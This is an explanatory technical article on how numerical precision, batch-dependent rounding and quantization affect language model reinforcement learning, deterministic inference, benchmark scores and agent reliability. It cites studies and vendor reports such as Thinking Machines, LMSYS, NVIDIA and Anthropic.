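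The two programs also gave different logarithms of the token probabilities. In an ordinary model from the same family, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.079 and were never larger than 1. In the mixture-of-experts model, the standard deviation was 0.336 and the largest difference was 10.47, which is a factor of about 35,000 in probability.

The choice of different experts at the current position explains only part of this. The standard deviation was still 0.240 where the programs chose the same experts in all layers, and it rose to 0.457 where they disagreed in seven or more. Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreements at earlier positions may have an effect, since each token draws on the text before it. They could not check this, because the programs had agreed on every earlier choice for only 0.25 percent of tokens.

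A common remedy, routing replay, records which experts the inference program used and makes the training program use the same ones. This removes the large jumps caused by using different experts, but not the ordinary rounding differences.

### Generating answers in 8 and 4 bits

Generating the answers often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers have a strong incentive to do it in 8 or 4 bits. If training stays in BF16, the difference in format adds a much larger mismatch than different kernels do. One solution is to use the same low-precision format in both programs, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling 2 Small.

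In July 2026, LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* reported six runs with a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion weights on eight B200 GPUs. One run used BF16, three used MXFP8 and two used NVFP4. The low-precision runs had a higher mismatch, but they generated answers faster and their rewards closely followed the BF16 run's.

This took more than choosing the same format. LMSYS made the two programs' conversion routines agree bit for bit, used routing replay and kept the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16. It used NVFP4 only for the experts, and only for generation and the forward pass, leaving the backward pass in BF16. (In a model like DeepSeek-V3, the experts contain about 98 percent of the weights.)

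LMSYS also gives each token's activations their own FP32 scale in NVFP4, instead of the usual single FP32 scale for the whole tensor. With a single scale, an outlier in one token affects the rounding of all the others. A later token could therefore change how an earlier one is rounded during training, which cannot happen during generation because the later token does not exist yet.

The NVFP4 runs still had occasional spikes in the gradient. Their training steps were slower than BF16 steps, partly because the software computed the new scales in a separate operation. All the low-precision runs used routing replay and BF16 for the last layers, so the reward curves do not show how much each precaution contributed.

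Training can also tolerate some mismatch from quantization. With mild quantization of the inference program, Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-weight model trained stably for 800 steps without correction. Corrections mattered more with coarser quantization, where score centering did better than importance sampling.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, go further and treat the quantized model as the one to improve, since people will use that model. Their method records the inference program's activations in each layer and substitutes them for the training program's own in the forward pass. The training program still computes the gradients in the backward pass. They prove that score centering is the special case that substitutes only the tokens' final scores.

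A test of the method used Sokoban, a puzzle game, and a model with 4 billion weights. The inference program used 8-bit weights and activations, and stored the keys and values of earlier tokens in 4 bits. The tested version of the method also gave less weight to tokens for which the two programs' activations differed too much. After 600 steps, the model scored 55.9 percent with this version and 45.6 percent with score centering. Adding truncated importance sampling to score centering slowed learning.

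On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the method matched score centering but took longer. It collapsed without the reduced weights for unreliable tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues consider this test somewhat unrealistic, because its crude 4-bit storage had cut the model's initial accuracy from 37 to 4 percent.

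## Why the same prompt can get different answers

A served language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so involves no random choices. Users usually request greedy decoding by setting a parameter called the temperature to 0.

In 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 responses gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

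### Random timing is not the cause

The common explanation is that a GPU divides a sum among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of addition changes from run to run, and so does the rounding.

Thinking Machines objects that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds. Its kernels either leave each sum to a single core or combine the partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports the same result for whole models on NVIDIA GPUs, as long as the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs did not change. The exceptions were kernels with atomic adds, which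 have become rare.

The batch size does change. It depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together, and it affects how the kernels split their sums. To show the effect, Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied the first row on its own. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, though the test exaggerates the problem because its sums contain products of up to a million that mostly cancel. Each calculation gives the same result every time it runs, so a server that received the same requests in the same batches would repeat its answers. But users can't control what other people send, or when. Thinking Machines expects the same variation on CPUs and TPUs.

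### Where the order of addition changes

Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention add long lists of numbers. A batch-invariant kernel must add the numbers for a given token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch.

Normalisation uses the sum of the squares of a token's activations. In a large batch, each core handles whole tokens and computes each sum by itself. In a small batch there are more cores than tokens, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores. The batch-invariant version keeps one core per token and leaves the rest idle. This adds little time, because a small batch doesn't take long to process.

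For a matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the result into tiles, and each core computes the dot products for one tile. A 1,024-by-1,024 result has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy the more than 100 cores of an H100. Splitting each dot product across several cores uses the idle ones but changes the order of addition. For very small batches, a fast kernel may also use a different matrix instruction, which can add products in a different order, or bypass the matrix units.

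The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines' kernel was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a 63 percent loss in speed with the same kernel on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so the slowdown depends heavily on the matrices and the chip.

Attention is the hardest of the three. The server caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the kernel sums over all of them for each new token. A single new token gives a GPU too little work, so the kernel has to split this sum. It usually chooses the number of parts that would keep all the cores busy, which depends on the batch. If it splits 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts, each has 250 tokens. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens form three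 full parts and one of 232, whatever the batch.

The order of additions can also depend on how much of the text is already in the cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the same numbers differently. To avoid this, the program writes the new keys and values into the cache first and then handles all 128 tokens the same way.

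With batch-invariant kernels for all three operations, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

The model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Usually the best token is far enough ahead that rounding doesn't matter. But BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two good candidates can easily be tied or one step apart. In tests of the small model Qwen3-4B, *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found that processing eight texts at a time instead of one moved the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25, or two such steps.

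*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, with the same text up to that point, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The gap between the two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A single BF16 step in one score could therefore explain the switch.

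*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied such flips by running models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. A model with 1.1 billion weights gave different outputs in the two formats on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the two highest-scoring tokens were tied in BF16 at the point where the outputs split. Where the outputs agreed, the gap between the top two scores was typically about 5.9. The rounding error accumulated in the earlier layers was similar in both groups, so the outcome depended mainly on how close the top two scores were.

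After a flip, the model continues from a different text, so all later probabilities change too. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then on a busy server. The two answers to a request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### Twelve configurations of the same model

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch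 sizes (8, 16 or 32).

The table shows the results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The first four rows are standard deviations across the 12 configurations.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME 2024, answer length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500, accuracy (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
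| MATH500, answer length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| MATH500, problems with more than one output | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |

In the paper's abstract, the first column appears as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Since these are standard deviations, the best and worst configurations differ by more than that. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, accuracy varied by about one percentage point, even though almost every output changed.

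Outputs also stayed identical for longer at higher precision. On AIME 2024, the reasoning model's outputs first differed after an average of about 46 tokens in BF16 and 430 in FP16, and never differed in FP32. The two ordinary models, whose answers were much shorter, varied less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME 2024 in BF16 and zero in FP16.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the different answers to the order in which parallel threads run, and Thinking Machines quotes their paper as an example of the common explanation. But Yuan and colleagues' greedy decoding tests compared different batch sizes and hardware, not repeated runs of one configuration, so the results fit Thinking Machines' explanation equally well.

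Running a model entirely in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32 but is presumably about as slow, because it does as much FP32 arithmetic. In six configurations on A100 GPUs, the reasoning model scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 every time with LayerCast, while its BF16 scores ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent. On MATH500, its LayerCast score still varied between 86.6 and 86.8 percent, because LayerCast makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition.

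Du and colleagues tried a fix that needs less computation. It recomputes only the last layer in FP32, and only when the two highest scores are less than 0.001 apart. This happened in about 1 percent of steps, and the recomputation added less than 4 percent to the running time. On one type of GPU, the fix raised the share of prompts with identical BF16 and FP16 outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points. It no longer helped at batch sizes of 8 or more, because errors from the earlier layers dominated.

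### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines timed vLLM generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B. It took 26 seconds with default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds when that version used a better attention kernel.

Developers soon built the idea into the major inference programs. SGLang, another widely used program, has a deterministic mode. With two of three attention kernels, this mode took 34 percent longer on average than the normal mode, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The mode also lets users set a seed for each request, so that answers repeat even when the model samples tokens at random. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

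All requests in a batch go through the same kernels, so one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down the rest. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the rate fell by more than half, to about 415.

### Checking tokens after generating them

LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their occasional flips. It relies on the fact that most kernels always add in the same order for a batch of a given size, wherever a token is in the batch. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, it works like this:

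1. Generate a few dozen tokens with the normal kernels, in whatever batch the server happens to be running.
2. Run the model over these tokens again, this time in parallel and in a batch of fixed size.
3. Compare the two sets of tokens. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, replace the mismatched one with the token from the second run, and discard the rest.
4. Replace the cached keys and values with those from the second run, and continue from there.

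Step 2 is much faster than generating the tokens, because the GPU can process them all at once. Step 4 is necessary because slightly different values in the cache could change a later token, even if all the tokens so far matched.

Checking more tokens at a time makes better use of the GPU but wastes more work after a mismatch. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, such as 64 tokens from each of eight requests. In tests with 4,096 requests that all required determinism, it regenerated 0 to 11 percent of the tokens, depending on prompt and answer length. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. When only one of 11 requests needed determinism, the server generated 911 tokens per second, about 2 percent less than in normal mode.

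### Deterministic serving in late 2026

Users still have to switch on batch invariance in vLLM, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that may reduce performance. It also doesn't yet work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores bit by bit under different conditions. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test on Llama-3.1-8B, but it failed many on Gemma3-4B, which vLLM doesn't list as tested. With vLLM's default attention kernel for Gemma3-4B, only 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed, and only 5 of 384 matched between tokens generated one at a time and the same tokens processed in parallel. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed on Gemma3-4B.

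Qin and colleagues' inference program, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof that its results do not depend on batching or caching. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

How much deterministic inference slows a model now depends mostly on the method. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the inference program switching between kernels or settings as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes these choices in advance and tunes them for the expected traffic. On two models with 30 and 70 billion weights, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang, while those programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

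The highest of these ratios come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could process them. In two tests at loads the servers could sustain, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. Detent is fast only if the traffic resembles what it was tuned for. One test took 4.17 times as long with settings for a different kind of traffic as it did with settings for its own.

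*CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the batch shape fixed, so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. With batches of four requests, BlockLock made vLLM 5.4 to 6.9 percent slower, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, and that their overhead is negligible when generating text.

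### Anthropic's missing token

Differences in precision can also cause faults. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs, one of which began with a mismatch between BF16 and FP32.

Claude normally draws each token at random from the most probable ones, taking enough of them to make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its program for Google's TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed the probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's compiler had moved some of the later operations to FP32 for speed. As a result, different operations identified different tokens as the most probable.

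As a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.702, which BF16 rounds to 0.703. One operation returns the rounded 0.703 as the highest probability. A second operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the unrounded 0.702 for the top token and so discards it.

Anthropic first added a workaround for temperature 0. In late August 2025, it rewrote the token selection to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens. Errors were supposed to occur only among the least probable of these, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

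The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic undid the change in September. It then switched to exact top-k, which had come to need much less compute, and moved some more operations to FP32.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its benchmark scores barely fell. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

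### Comparing benchmark scores

Rounding alone can change a model's score on a small benchmark by several points. Yuan and colleagues got scores of 37 and 53 percent on AIME 2024 from the same model by changing the batch size and the number of GPUs. Most readers would take a gap that large between two versions of a model as evidence that one was better.

On larger benchmarks, the changes mostly cancel out in the overall score. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. *Factorized Context Attention* treats differences of up to three answers out of 225 as noise, because it found that changing the batch size could shift the total by that much.

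The choice of inference program can matter more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.6 percent on GSM8K with SGLang and 74.1 percent with LMDeploy. Such a large gap on so many problems may have causes besides rounding. Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by only 0.2 points.

Small changes to the prompt can also have a larger effect than rounding. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that changing the date in the model's instructions moved its accuracy more than changing the batch size, number format or GPU did.

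Deterministic software makes a score repeatable but not more accurate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6 percent on GSM8K with SGLang's deterministic mode, and 93.5 or 94.2 percent with Detent, depending on its settings. Each score was repeatable, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to each problem at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars. The average of 16 BF16 runs of the reasoning model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4 points. If only a single greedy run is feasible, they recommend FP32.

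## What low precision costs a deployed model

A model's answers can change with the batch size or the type of GPU even if its number format stays the same. Many companies also convert the finished model to 8 or 4 bits, which makes it cheaper to run but adds much larger rounding errors. Large models usually lose about a point or less on standard tests, though the scores may not reflect all of the damage. Small models can lose several points.

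### Weights, activations and the KV cache

To generate a token, a chip uses the model's weights, the activations that pass between layers, and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. A program can quantize each separately. Engineers write W4A16 for a model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A4 when both are 4-bit.

Four-bit weights take up less memory and are faster to read from it, but the arithmetic speeds up only if the activations have 4 bits too. In a W4A16 model, which has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the kernel converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

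The KV cache grows with the length of the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models. The one with 7 billion weights has 36 layers, each of which stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. In BF16, one token therefore takes up

`36 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes`

At the model's limit of about 524,000 tokens, the cache for a single text takes 77 gigabytes, compared with 18 for the weights. NVFP4 weights would save about 13 gigabytes, while an 8-bit cache would save nearly 39.

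Saving memory can matter more than faster arithmetic. Hopper GPUs have 8-bit matrix units but no 4-bit ones. Even so, NVIDIA found that on Hopper, a W4A16 version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which stores weights in 4 bits and multiplies in BF16, was at least as fast as a version with 8-bit weights and activations in the range it cared about. The 4-bit version fills about half the memory of eight H100s, while the 8-bit version would have filled about 84 percent. The extra free memory allows larger batches.

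### Converting a finished model

The way to produce a low-precision model that takes the least compute is post-training quantization, which converts the model after training. The weights are already known, but the activations depend on the input, so the developer runs sample texts through the model and records how large the activations get. This step is called calibration. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used 512 samples of 4,096 tokens, and the whole conversion took less than two hours on eight B200 GPUs.

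The sample texts can also help with rounding the weights. Suppose a layer has two weights of 2.4, both inputs are 1, and the format can store only whole numbers. Rounding to nearest gives 2 and 2, so the output is 4 instead of 4.8. Rounding one weight up to 3 makes that weight less accurate but brings the output to 5, which is closer to 4.8. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used conversion methods, try to preserve a layer's output on the sample texts rather than the value of each weight.

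Calibration is harder for mixture-of-experts models, because an expert that rarely runs processes few of the sample texts. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion weights, sends each token to only 8 of 192 experts. NVFP4's tensor scale for activations is fixed in advance, so any later input larger than those in the samples would be clamped. The K2-Horizon team avoided this by sending every sample token through every expert. This can make the scale larger than necessary, which rounds small values more coarsely, but the team considered that less harmful than clamping large ones.

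Developers rarely convert every layer to low precision. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, only the experts chosen separately for each token are in NVFP4. The experts that process every token are in FP8, as are the Mamba layers, which replace most of the attention layers and summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size state. The attention layers stay in BF16. NVIDIA reports that the conversion shrank the model from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes.

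A smaller rounding error doesn't guarantee a better model. NVIDIA used Four Over Six to choose the scales for Ultra's 4-bit weights. Another method, which searched for the scale with the smallest squared error, reduced the error by a further 27 percent but did not consistently improve test scores. When the Mamba layers were also in NVFP4, the model kept only about 85 percent of its BF16 scores with Four Over Six, compared with 98 percent with ordinary scaling.

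### Training with simulated rounding, and distillation

If conversion degrades a model too much, developers can train the model to tolerate rounding. In quantization-aware training, the program rounds the weights in the forward pass but applies the updates to an unrounded copy, so the model learns weights that work well after rounding. The multiplications still run in high precision during training, so this method reduces the resources needed to run the finished model but not to train it. Pretraining in NVFP4 also exposes a model to rounding, which may be one reason Nemotron 3 Ultra tolerates conversion well.

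Distillation uses the high-precision model as a teacher. The low-precision model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just to predict the token in the training text. If the teacher gives one token 60 percent and another 40 percent, the low-precision model is trained to match those probabilities. Distillation is useful when the original model went through several stages of training that would be hard to repeat in low precision.

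Both methods need extra training, and some rounding is hard to simulate. In Mamba layers, for example, the inference program stores a state after each token, but the efficient algorithm used in training processes many tokens at once and never computes that state. NVIDIA therefore looked for a way to reduce the rounding error in the state without training.

### Scores by format and model size

The table shows the change from BF16, in percentage points, in each K2-Horizon model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The integer formats are for personal computers.

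| Model | FP8 | NVFP4 | 8-bit integers | Mostly 4-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 billion weights | 0.0 | −0.6 | – | – |
| 36 billion | +0.4 | – | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 32 billion | +0.1 | −1.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| 7 billion | −1.2 | – | +0.3 | −2.1 |
| 3.7 billion | – | – | −1.8 | −6.9 |
| 0.9 billion | – | – | −0.9 | −5.3 |

Rounding is unlikely to have made the larger models better, so their gains of up to 0.8 points are probably noise. Losses of that size could be noise too, but the two smallest models lost much more at 4 bits.

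The K2-Horizon team also tried to separate the effects of rounding weights and activations. With 4-bit weights, the largest model's average on three tests changed by −0.74 points with 4-bit activations, −0.07 with 8-bit and +0.75 with 16-bit. The team concluded that the loss came from rounding the activations. But these were single runs, and the unexplained gain with 16-bit activations is as large as the loss with 4-bit ones. Results for Nemotron 3 Ultra offer some support for the conclusion. With 4-bit weights, it scored higher with 16-bit activations than with 4-bit ones on four of five tests, though by at most 1.3 points.

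Comparisons between 4-bit formats depend on how the developer converts the model. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that better scaling reduced MXFP4's average disadvantage against NVFP4 from 10 percent to less than 1 percent. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) tested many conversion settings on six models. The best MXFP4 version beat the best NVFP4 version on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but NVFP4 did better on Qwen3-1.7B and the Llama models. The choice of settings could affect accuracy as much as the choice of format.

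### Does more training make a model harder to quantize?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that models trained on more data lose more when quantized afterwards. They trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on up to 26 billion tokens, converted the weights to fewer bits, and fitted the increase in loss with

`increase = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)`

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight after conversion, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the increase depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Each bit removed multiplies the increase by the same factor.

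The formula implies that extra training eventually makes the quantized model worse, while still improving the original. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained for longer stores more information in its weights, so the same rounding error does more harm. This would be a problem for small models, which companies often train on very large datasets to make them cheap to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per weight, twice the highest ratio in the experiments.

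Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) that the learning rate explains most of how quantization damage changes during training. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit conversion stayed nearly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell at the end of training.

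They also trained models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Conversion damaged them all about equally. When they repeated Kumar's experiments with this kind of schedule, the damage grew more slowly with data in a 70-million-weight model and stayed level in a 160-million-weight one.

Lowering the learning rate improves the unquantized model, so developers can't just keep it high to limit the damage from quantization. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak rate can reduce that damage, as can averaging the weights of several checkpoints. In the OLMo 2 models, 3-bit quantization degraded an averaged model less than it degraded any of the individual checkpoints.

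The K2-Horizon results fit the model-size part of Kumar's formula. The models with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion weights were all pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and at 4 bits the smallest lost 6.9 points, the middle one 2.1 and the largest none. These results do not settle the dispute over whether more data harms a model of a given size. Both groups converted only the weights, so their results may not apply to formats such as NVFP4 with 4-bit activations.

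### Long answers and long inputs

A test with short answers may miss damage that appears on other tasks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), converting Llama-3.1-8B to NVFP4 lowered its score on the knowledge test MMLU by 1.3 points, less than the margin of error. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, fell from 85.8 to 82.0 percent. The comparison used 200 questions from each test and five random seeds.

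*ReSET* (2026) notes that quantization errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. The stored state of Nemotron 3 Super's Mamba layers is a clear example. For each new token, a layer updates its state as

`new state = A × old state + B × input`

where A and B depend on the token. The rounding error in the old state passes into the new one, and then into every later state. NVIDIA normally stored the state in FP32. When it stored the state of an early version of the model in FP16 instead, rounding to nearest, the model's answers on the programming test LiveCodeBench became 37 percent longer. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73.2 percent compared with 72.9, so a comparison of scores alone would have missed the problem.

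Stochastic rounding brought the answers back to their original length, which NVIDIA attributes to the absence of rounding bias. Sixteen-bit integers with block scales worked nearly as well. In simulations at 8 bits, integers were also more accurate than FP8, probably because they have more significant digits.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses stochastic rounding for this state, produced answers 4 to 9 percent longer in NVFP4 than in BF16 on five tests. The longer answers use up a little of the time that 4-bit arithmetic saves.

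Performance on long inputs also decided how many bits NVIDIA gave Ultra. NVIDIA tested an unfinished version of the model at five average precisions, from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per weight. Most scores varied only within the noise. The exception was AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, where the score rose from 62.3 to 64.7 percent when NVIDIA put some sensitive layers in FP8, for an average of 5.03 bits. More bits brought no further gain. The K2-Horizon comparison used short inputs, so it doesn't show how well the quantized models handle the long texts they accept.

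### Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16 and NVFP4

NVIDIA published scores for both versions of the finished Ultra model. The table shows a selection, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | BF16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Working in a command-line terminal | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | The same, in several programming languages | 67.7 | 65.8 |
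| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| GDPVal | Office and professional work | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| RULER | Retrieval from a million tokens of text | 94.7 | 94.0 |

These scores have no error bars, but NVIDIA also reports a separate evaluation of both versions on five of the tests, which indicates the noise. There, the BF16 model scored 63.7 percent on AA-LCR instead of 65.4, and the NVFP4 model scored 86.4 on GPQA instead of 87.9. Differences of up to about 1.7 points can therefore arise without any change of format, and the gains on GDPVal and GPQA are smaller than that.

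The losses on Terminal Bench and BrowseComp are larger, but scores on agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools, may also vary more between runs. NVFP4 scored lower on six of NVIDIA's eight agent benchmarks, and its average across all eight was 1.1 points lower. If the format made no difference, six or more of the eight scores would still be lower about one time in seven. NVIDIA ran the two versions on different releases of vLLM, so some of the difference may come from the software. The results are consistent with a loss of about two points on programming tasks but do not establish it.

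### Agents with the same score and more mistakes

An agent can often recover from a mistake, so its final score is a poor measure of the damage caused by low precision. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* with simulated customer service conversations where a model has to call the right software tools. They compared models in BF16, with 8-bit weights and with 4-bit weights, using 456 conversations for each version. Repeating one set of conversations changed the score by about 1.5 points.

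Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7 percent in BF16 and 65.4 percent with 4-bit weights on telephone support tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. Nearly all of these were mistakes the BF16 model also made, but less often. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding mostly flips decisions that were already close. With 8-bit weights, the error rate did not rise.

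The score stayed level because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the 4-bit model fell 16.7 points behind. This was the most severe of ten comparisons. The error rate did not change significantly in eight of them, and Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely called missing tools in BF16, were hardly affected.

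Quantization can also change how an agent reaches its answers. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four models 115 competitive programming problems and a tool for running their code. None of the 4-bit versions was significantly less accurate than BF16, although the test could easily miss a real loss because the models solved so few problems. The largest drop, from 13.9 to 10.7 percent, narrowly missed significance. Over three runs, the smallest model in BF16 solved 17 problems without running code and 10 after running it. After conversion with AWQ, it solved 25, all after running code.

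Results for agents also depend on the test. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15 percent on realistic applications. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered when a tool temporarily failed. With one prompt, the 4-bit Llama model was 17.5 points ahead when each version was scored only on tasks it could do when no tool failed. The two versions were equal on tasks that both could do, and the 8-bit model was 28.3 points ahead on all tasks.

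### Refusals, truthfulness and calibration

Accuracy tests do not show whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests. Neither NVIDIA's comparison of the two Ultra versions nor K2-Horizon's comparison of formats includes a test of refusals. The K2-Horizon team ran 88 sets of safety questions, but to compare models of different sizes, not different formats. Jang and colleagues cite earlier studies of single answers, rather than of agents, in which compression made models state more falsehoods and weakened some safety-related behaviour.

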